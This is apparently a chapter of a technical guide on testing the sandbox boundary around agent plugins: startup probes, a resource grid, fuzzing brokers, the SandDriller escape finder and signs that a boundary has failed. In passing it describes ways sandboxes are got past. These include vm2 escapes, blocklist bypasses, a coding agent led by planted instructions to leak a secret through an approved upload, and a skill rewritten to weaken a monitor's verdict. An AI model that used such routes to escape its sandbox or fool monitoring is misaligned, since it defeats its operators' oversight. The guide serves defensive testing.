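A website can send a content security policy with a page, which specifies the scripts the browser may run there. If the policy restricts scripts and does not include `'unsafe-eval'`, the browser blocks `eval`, the `Function` constructor and timers that are given code as a string. This is useful for a platform's control panel, where an attacker's script could act as the logged-in operator, but it has no effect on the Node.js process behind the panel.

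Restricted evaluators run the text in the host process but give it access to fewer objects. Examples are n8n's original design and the compartments of Hardened JavaScript. Compartments are sounder because they limit what the text can access and don't depend on recognising every dangerous way of writing an operation. They still can't stop an endless loop in a rule.

Cohen recommends isolation at runtime, such as in a separate process, because rewriting a syntax tree will always have edge cases. For the calendar rule, the host would start a restricted process with no credentials, send it the titles and lengths of the meetings, and receive a list of event numbers. Users could then write any JavaScript they liked. Copying the data and waiting for an answer could become slow in a product like n8n, where a workflow may contain many expressions and run them for each record. Keeping one process open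 for several expressions saves time, but one user's expression could then interfere with the next user's, so the host should at least start a new process for each user.

The host also needs to check the rule's answer, because a malicious rule can return the wrong event numbers even if its process has no token to steal. If the host only displays the result, the user sees the wrong meetings, but if it deletes every event on the list, the user loses them. The host should confirm that each number belongs to an event it sent, and ask the user before doing anything that is hard to reverse.

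Rules as data are the best choice for the calendar plugin, since a user who wants to hide short meetings needs only a few fields and comparisons. If the plugin's author later wants to offer full JavaScript, the plugin can evaluate it in its own restricted process, where it already has the events it needs. The broker would then not need to accept rules as text, and the builder could remove `events.filter` from the calls the broker offers.

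## Testing the boundary

With `events.filter` removed, the design gives the calendar plugin a restricted process and a broker with a few narrow calls, and the host never evaluates the plugin's text. But on a real machine, a missing program or a wrong setting can leave the plugin with all the user's access, and this may go unnoticed because everything still works.

### Checking that the sandbox is on

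Testing begins by checking whether the process that runs the plugin is sandboxed, because some platforms carry on without a sandbox when it fails to start. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands depends on Bubblewrap. According to Anthropic, if Bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. Installing Bubblewrap may not be enough, because the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops it from creating the namespaces it needs. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code return an error instead of running commands unsandboxed.

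Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox if its permission rules allow. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns this off. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so a tester has to check everything else separately.

One of OpenClaw's two commands for testing the boundary is `openclaw sandbox explain`. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, it prints the sandbox mode, the tools available in the sandbox and whether a given session is sandboxed. The session matters because the `non-main` mode sandboxes group chats but leaves the user's main conversation on the host. A tester who checks only a group chat could wrongly assume that the main conversation is sandboxed too.

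The other command, `openclaw security audit`, looks for risky settings. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists a warning for container settings that have no effect because the sandbox is off, and critical findings for a sandbox that shares the host's network or can open credential folders. A plain audit reads only configuration and files. According to OpenClaw, the `--deep` option adds live checks of the host and scans plugin code, but only up to 500 files per plugin. A clean audit is therefore good evidence about the settings but weaker evidence about what the sandbox blocks.

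Both commands can also mislead users about plugins. According to OpenClaw's *Supported capability matrix*, plugin and MCP tools run on the host side even when the session is sandboxed. If the calendar plugin were a native OpenClaw plugin, `sandbox explain` could correctly report a sandboxed session while the plugin ran on the host side, where the user's keys are.

The best way to test the boundary is to try something it should block. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which measures how well coding agents work under security restrictions. Before each run, small probes confirm that every restriction is active, and the run stops if one is not. The invented host can do the same by running a probe in the plugin's process each time it starts, before loading the plugin. The probe tries to read a file outside the exports folder and to contact a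 test server. If either attempt succeeds, the host refuses to load the plugin.

### A grid of 54 cells

Two probes are enough for a start-up check, but a full test has to cover all nine classes of code in the calendar plugin's inventory. Each class could reach six kinds of resource, which gives 54 combinations to test.

| Resource | What a probe tries to do |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, change or delete something outside the permitted folder |
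| Secrets | Find a key in environment variables, settings or credential files |
| Network | Contact an outside server, the local network or another service on the machine |
| Processes | Start a program, or stop or debug one that is already running |
| Other plugins | Read or change another plugin's code, data or messages |
| Host memory | Reach a variable, function or object that belongs to the host |

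The tester should write down the expected result for each cell before running the tests, because surprises are easy to explain away afterwards. Each expected result is "denied", "allowed" within a stated limit, or "not covered". The plugin sandbox covers the plugin's entry file and its 40 packages, which account for 12 cells. The other 42 cells are "not covered" unless a different control applies, such as a separate sandbox around the agent's shell tool, in which case the cell should name that control. A platform's maker could show a perfect score by publishing only the 12 cells that the plugin sandbox covers.

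Testers can start with the 51 tests in *SandboxEval* (2025), a suite for systems that run untrusted code. The tests check whether code can expose sensitive information, alter the file system, contact outside servers or perform dangerous operations. A plugin sandbox also needs tests for interference between plugins and for every call to the broker.

### What makes a test sound

Take the cell for the plugin's time-zone package and the network. The package should not be able to contact a server directly, and a sound test of this has six steps:

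1. The tester starts a server on another machine and generates a random marker, a fake secret that exists nowhere else.
2. The tester runs a harmless probe without the sandbox. The probe sends the marker to the server, and the server receives it.
3. The same probe runs as part of the time-zone package inside the plugin's process. Nothing should arrive.
4. The plugin asks the broker for a list of public holidays, which it is allowed to do. The list should arrive.
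5. The tester repeats the second step to confirm that the server was still working.
6. The tester records the result from the server's own log and discards the marker.

The unsandboxed run is a positive control. Without it, a misspelt address or a crashed server would look like a working sandbox. A fresh marker for each run prevents the tester from mistaking an old leak for a new one.

The evidence should come from outside the sandbox because a log of blocked requests covers only the requests the sandbox detected. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a coding agent ordinary tasks while planting instructions for it to leak a fake secret or change protected files. They measured the results with their own servers and file hashes rather than the security controls' logs.

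In Singh and Srinivasa's 410 main runs, a strict sandbox with no network prevented all the harm they looked for. But legitimate tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 runs in the smaller set and 12 of 24 in the larger one. All 14 failures were uploads that the user wanted. They then added a program on the host that sent approved requests, much like the calendar broker. This made the uploads work again. Attacks that put the secret into an upload also worked again, because the program checked where each request was going but not what it contained.

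They then made the program reject any upload containing a complete line from the secret file. Legitimate uploads still worked, but two attacks in the larger set succeeded by sending only the secret value, without the name before it on the line.

Their measuring tool had a similar weakness. In a separate study of 72 runs, it missed three leaks that the researchers later recovered by decoding what their servers had received. A tester who searches a server's log for the exact marker could also miss encoded leaks. It is safer to keep everything the server receives and treat any unexpected data as a failure.

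A sandbox that blocks everything would pass every denial test, so permitted work needs tests too. Those tests can fail for several reasons, including that the sandbox's limits make the task impossible. Davidovich and colleagues ran twelve coding agents on 89 programming tasks under strict limits, and every agent solved fewer than it had without limits. The researchers first found a working solution within the limits for 82 of the tasks and established that the other seven required something the limits prohibited.

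Some failures came from the scoring. In one task, the original checker rejected every solution under the strict limits, but 80.6% passed after the researchers corrected the checker. So if the calendar plugin fails to write an export, the tester should rule out a faulty test before loosening the sandbox.

### Some cells for the calendar plugin

The cells below assume the final design, in which the broker holds the calendar token and the plugin has no direct network access.

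| Code | Resource | Probe | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin's entry file | Files | Read a marker file in the user's home folder | Denied |
| Plugin's entry file | Files | Write a calendar file to the exports folder | Allowed |
| Plugin's entry file | Secrets | Look in its own environment variables for a marker planted in the host's | Marker absent |
| Plugin's time-zone package | Network | Send a marker to a test server | Denied |
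| Plugin's time-zone package | Processes | Make the host open its debugger | Denied |
| Plugin's entry file | Other plugins | Change a file in a second test plugin's folder | Denied |
| Plugin's entry file | Host memory | Replace the `push` method of arrays | Host's arrays unaffected |
| Lifecycle script | Files | Write a marker file to the user's home folder | **Not covered** |
| Host's time-zone package | Secrets | Read the marker in the host's environment variables | **Not covered** |
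| Host, evaluating text | Secrets | Evaluate an expression that reads the same marker | **Not covered** |

In the last three rows, the probe should succeed. The plugin and the host may use identical copies of the time-zone package, but the host's copy runs outside the sandbox with the host's access. Recording these cells as "passed" would be wrong, and omitting them would be worse, because a reader would assume the sandbox protects the keys from every package.

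If the host's package can't find the marker, the tester should find out why. The operator may have moved the keys to a gateway outside the host. That is an improvement, but the gateway then protects the keys, so it needs its own tests.

"Not covered" is the right result when the host evaluates its own text, but if the plugin can supply that text, the broker has a flaw. A simple test is to put `1234 * 4321` into every text field of every broker call, then search the host's replies, logs and stored data for 5332114. If that number appears, some part of the host has run the text as code. The test can miss an evaluator that discards its result, so the builder still needs the list of evaluators described earlier.

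### Fuzzing the calls that cross the boundary

The grid contains only attacks that somebody has thought of. Fuzzing can find others by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for bad results. A fuzzer for the calendar broker would send messages with missing fields, huge strings, impossible dates and unfamiliar characters. It would also send calls in the wrong order and several at once.

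Many fuzzers look for crashes, but the broker can fail without crashing, for example by moving another employee's meeting. For a fuzzer to detect such failures, the tester has to turn the broker's rules into automatic checks, such as a check that no request ever affects a calendar other than the test user's.

It also helps to test a sandbox from the position of an attacker already inside it. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) does this for the heap sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine in Node.js and Chrome. The heap sandbox keeps most JavaScript objects in one region of memory, so that an attacker who corrupts them can't reach the rest of the process. The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled this region, and their tool, SbxBrk, changes values in it at the moment when trusted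 code outside the region reads them.

SbxBrk found 19 security bugs. In one comparison, it found six, while a modified version of Google's ordinary JavaScript fuzzer found one. Several of the bugs involved trusted code that read a value twice and assumed it had not changed in between. The folder swap that Zed guards against exploits the same kind of mistake. A broker can avoid this mistake by copying each message once and using only the copy.

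The researchers then repeated the comparison with SbxBrk's feedback switched off, so that it no longer kept the inputs that reached new parts of the program and built on them. Without this feedback, it found none of the six bugs, even though each version of the test ran ten times for three days on a large server. When a fuzzer finds nothing, the fuzzer itself may be poor. One way to check is to put a few known flaws back into a test copy of the broker and see whether the fuzzer finds them.

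### SandDriller

AlHamdan and Staicu (2023), in *SandDriller*, automated the search for escapes from JavaScript sandboxes such as vm2. SandDriller looks for host objects that have got inside the sandbox, in five steps:

1. It takes ordinary JavaScript programs, mostly from the test collection for the language standard. Its authors suspected that harmless code using obscure features would expose flaws.
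2. It adds a check wherever an outside object could enter, such as a function's arguments, its return value or a caught error.
3. Each check examines everything reachable from the object. It looks for a secret value planted in the host, a route to the `require` function, and a basic object type that doesn't belong to the sandbox.
4. If the object type looks foreign, SandDriller tries to use it to set a flag in the host. After the run, it checks from outside whether the flag is there.
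5. When the escape works, SandDriller removes as much of the program as it can, so that a person can see the cause.

It also generates up to five variants of each program, using a pattern that appears in 9 of 27 known escapes. In this pattern, the code throws a function as an error, catches it, and then calls it.

AlHamdan and Staicu tested six sandboxes with 46,606 programs on three versions of Node.js. The tests took about 17 hours and included more than three billion checks. They found more than 115,000 security violations and 48 crashes, which the researchers traced to 13 problems. The number of violations is a poor measure of how bad a sandbox is, because one flaw can affect thousands of test programs.

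`ses`, an implementation of Hardened JavaScript, was the only sandbox in which SandDriller found no escape. This supports the earlier case for compartments, but incomplete test runs weaken that support. Only about two in five of the runs that used the language standard's tests finished in `ses` without an error or a timeout. Some failed because `ses` deliberately blocks certain operations, and others because the test setup lacked objects the programs needed. SandDriller could not fully test what those programs would have done next.

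One problem was in Node.js itself. Under certain conditions, its `vm` module created errors that belonged to the host, and sandboxes built on `vm` could not intercept them. A vm2 escape based on this problem worked on Node.js 15.12 and 16.12 but not on 14.15, so testing only on 14.15 would have missed it.

SandDriller is most useful for a builder who keeps JavaScript sandboxes inside the host, such as compartments around the host's packages. The prototype is public and accepts any set of self-contained JavaScript files, but its Node.js versions date from 2021 or earlier, so it may need work. It wouldn't find a flaw in the kernel, in the broker's rules or in a legitimate function that exposes too much. AlHamdan and Staicu acknowledge that it can find escapes but can't prove there are none.

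Testers can also find some flaws in a strong mechanism without such a tool. During the same research, AlHamdan and Staicu examined `jailed`, which runs untrusted code in a separate process. That process still had access to Node.js's powerful built-in functions, and a file probe from the grid could have exposed the problem in seconds.

### Testing a WebAssembly runtime

Very thorough testing can still miss critical flaws, as it did in Wasmtime, the WebAssembly runtime described earlier. Its developers write it mainly in Rust, fuzz it continuously and use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that part of a program follows its specification. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) nevertheless announced 12 flaws at once, including the two critical escapes. The developers had found 11 of them with AI tools during a three-week search.

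Wasmtime had a fuzzer to check that valid text passed correctly between WebAssembly components, but nobody had written one for invalid text, and three of the flaws involved invalid text. The project's fuzzing service had no ARM64 machines, so Wasmtime had no continuous fuzzing for that processor type. The developers don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have caught the ARM64 flaws.

Formal verification missed one of the critical escapes because nobody had updated the mathematical model to include the change that introduced the flaw in version 32.0.0. When the developers updated the model, verification found the flaw. A proof therefore needs to be rerun whenever the code it covers changes.

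The AI search found nothing new after its second week, which may mean that few flaws remained or that those tools had reached their limit. Any builder should now consider this method, particularly for a broker, which is much smaller than Wasmtime. An attacker can run the same search, so an old clean result becomes less reassuring as models improve.

### Regression tests and outside attackers

Each time the builder fixes an escape, the probe that revealed it should become a permanent regression test, which checks that the flaw has not returned. Other products' advisories are also a useful source of probes. AlHamdan and Staicu tried escapes from other sandboxes on SandTrap, which a separate team had built, and three worked.

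For the calendar platform, vm2's long record of vulnerabilities could provide tests for host objects that leak through errors and promises. Claude Code's past flaws suggest testing that no plugin file runs before the user approves it. These tests should include variations on each published exploit as well as the original, because researchers bypassed several fixes in vm2 and n8n by writing the same operation differently.

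Lists of forbidden commands most need to be tested by trying to bypass them. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, which has a language model suggest ways around a list and then tries them in a sandbox. Of the 1,709 lists from GitHub that it tested, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A regression test that only checks that `rm` is still on the list would pass on almost all of them.

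Regression tests are poor at finding new kinds of flaws. People who did not build the sandbox may do better because they don't share the builder's assumptions. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers need different methods for different parts of an agent. Fixed rules can identify a program with a known vulnerability, and a language model can look for unknown flaws in a tool's source code. But some weaknesses appear only when a tester interacts with the running agent, so reading code alone will miss them.

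A bounty pays outsiders to find flaws, and what they look for depends largely on its rules. Rashidi also describes the coding agent category at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026. An entry had to cross a security boundary during common use, for example when the agent opened a malicious repository. The rules excluded attacks that only tricked the model into saying something bad or that needed an unsafe mode. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and one flaw in Codex earned $40,000.

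Similar rules would suit a plugin sandbox. The builder could put a marker in the host's environment variables, let researchers install any plugin on a test machine, and pay whoever obtains the marker. If nobody claims the money, the sandbox may be strong, or the reward may be too small to attract capable people. A bounty also produces no evidence about attacks its rules exclude.

### What 300 clean trials show

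Suppose the tester runs 300 independent trials of one kind of attack and every one fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = about 0.0099, or 1%
```

If about 300 trials produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% for that kind of trial. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

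The trials have to be independent and differ in some way that matters. Running the same file probe 300 times on one machine usually gives the same answer 300 times, so it counts as little more than one trial. Singh and Srinivasa likewise warn against treating their repeated runs as independent samples.

The calculation applies to attacks that depend partly on chance, such as replacing a folder with a link at exactly the right moment. Suppose such an attack works once in 1,000 attempts. A test of 300 trials would miss it 74% of the time, but an attacker whose plugin can try 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The builder therefore has to remove the cause of this sort of flaw, because an attacker can overcome a low success rate by retrying.

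The calculation is even less useful for predicting what an adaptive attacker can do. A tester's 300 trials sample only the attacks the tester could imagine, whereas an attacker looks for one that works and then uses it every time. The researchers who studied dependency steering adapted their attack on a small scale when they rewrote a skill to weaken the verdict of a service that ran and monitored it. Singh and Srinivasa left adaptive attackers out of their study, so its clean results don't apply to such attackers either.

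A useful test report therefore makes narrow claims. It might read: "On Node.js 26 and Ubuntu 24.04, the plugin failed to contact our server in 300 trials with different addresses and methods. The same probes succeeded without the sandbox. We did not test kernel flaws, and host packages are not covered." An operator can compare this setup with the machine that will run the plugin.

### When to test again

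Such a report describes one combination of software, and several ordinary changes can make it out of date.

| Change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Node.js or another runtime | New features open new routes, as happened repeatedly with vm2 |
| Compiler or build options | Trusted code may read memory at different moments |
| Processor type | A flaw may exist on only one type, as with Wasmtime on ARM64 |
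| Operating system | A new security policy may stop the sandbox from starting |
| Sandbox settings | An old container may keep running with the old settings |
| Broker calls or permissions | The plugin gains a new way to affect the host |
| Plugin or package update | New hooks or scripts may run outside the sandbox |

The compiler can also affect the sandbox boundary, which is easy to overlook. Compiler optimisations change when a program reads a value from memory, and Bars and colleagues found one V8 bug in a build without the usual optimisations. They also built V8 with two compiler versions released six months apart, and 2.84% of the source lines that read from memory produced a different number of reads. Most of those differences are probably harmless, but a builder can't assume that the same source code always gives the same boundary.

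The entry on settings is based on a flaw in OpenClaw, described in an advisory that GitLab lists. OpenClaw decided whether to replace a container after a settings change by comparing hashes of the old and new settings. It sorted some lists before hashing, so changing only their order did not change the hash, and OpenClaw could keep a container with outdated settings. A tester should therefore probe the running container instead of relying on the settings file.

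The grid is easy to automate, so a platform can run it after every change and every night. Fuzzing takes longer, so a platform can reasonably run a short session for each change to the broker and a long one before a release.

### Signs that the boundary has failed

A successful escape may leave no entry in the sandbox's log, so an operator needs evidence from other places here too. Several signs are worth an automatic alert:

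- **Someone uses a planted key.** The operator can leave fake credentials in places that no plugin should be able to read. An attempt to log in with one means that some code or person has read it. A different key in each place shows where the leak began.
- **The calendar company's records don't match the broker's.** If the company lists a change that the broker never requested and the user did not make, someone may be using the token elsewhere.
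- **The plugin's account does something new.** Examples are starting a shell, connecting without the proxy or owning a file outside the exports folder.
- **Protected files change.** The most important are the agent's settings, hooks, scheduled jobs and other plugins' code.
- **The plugin answers when its process is not running.** The host may have loaded the plugin into its own process.
- **Installed packages differ from the recorded versions.** OpenClaw's security audit has a warning for this. It can have an innocent cause, such as a manual update, but it also means that earlier test results may no longer apply.

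OpenClaw logs each tool call that its sandbox policy blocks, but these refusals are harder to interpret. A sudden increase may mean that a plugin is trying to escape the sandbox, though the policy blocked those attempts. A sudden drop to zero can be more worrying, because it may mean that the sandbox is off. The start-up probe helps detect this because it should produce at least one refusal every time the plugin starts.

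If one of these signs is real, stopping the plugin is not enough, because its code may already be running in the host or in a scheduled job. The operator should disconnect the machine, save the logs somewhere the host can't change them, and assume the attacker has every secret the host could reach. Anyone about to revoke a token should first heed the warning about ChainDrop. Once the builder has found the cause, they should add the probe that reproduces it to the grid.
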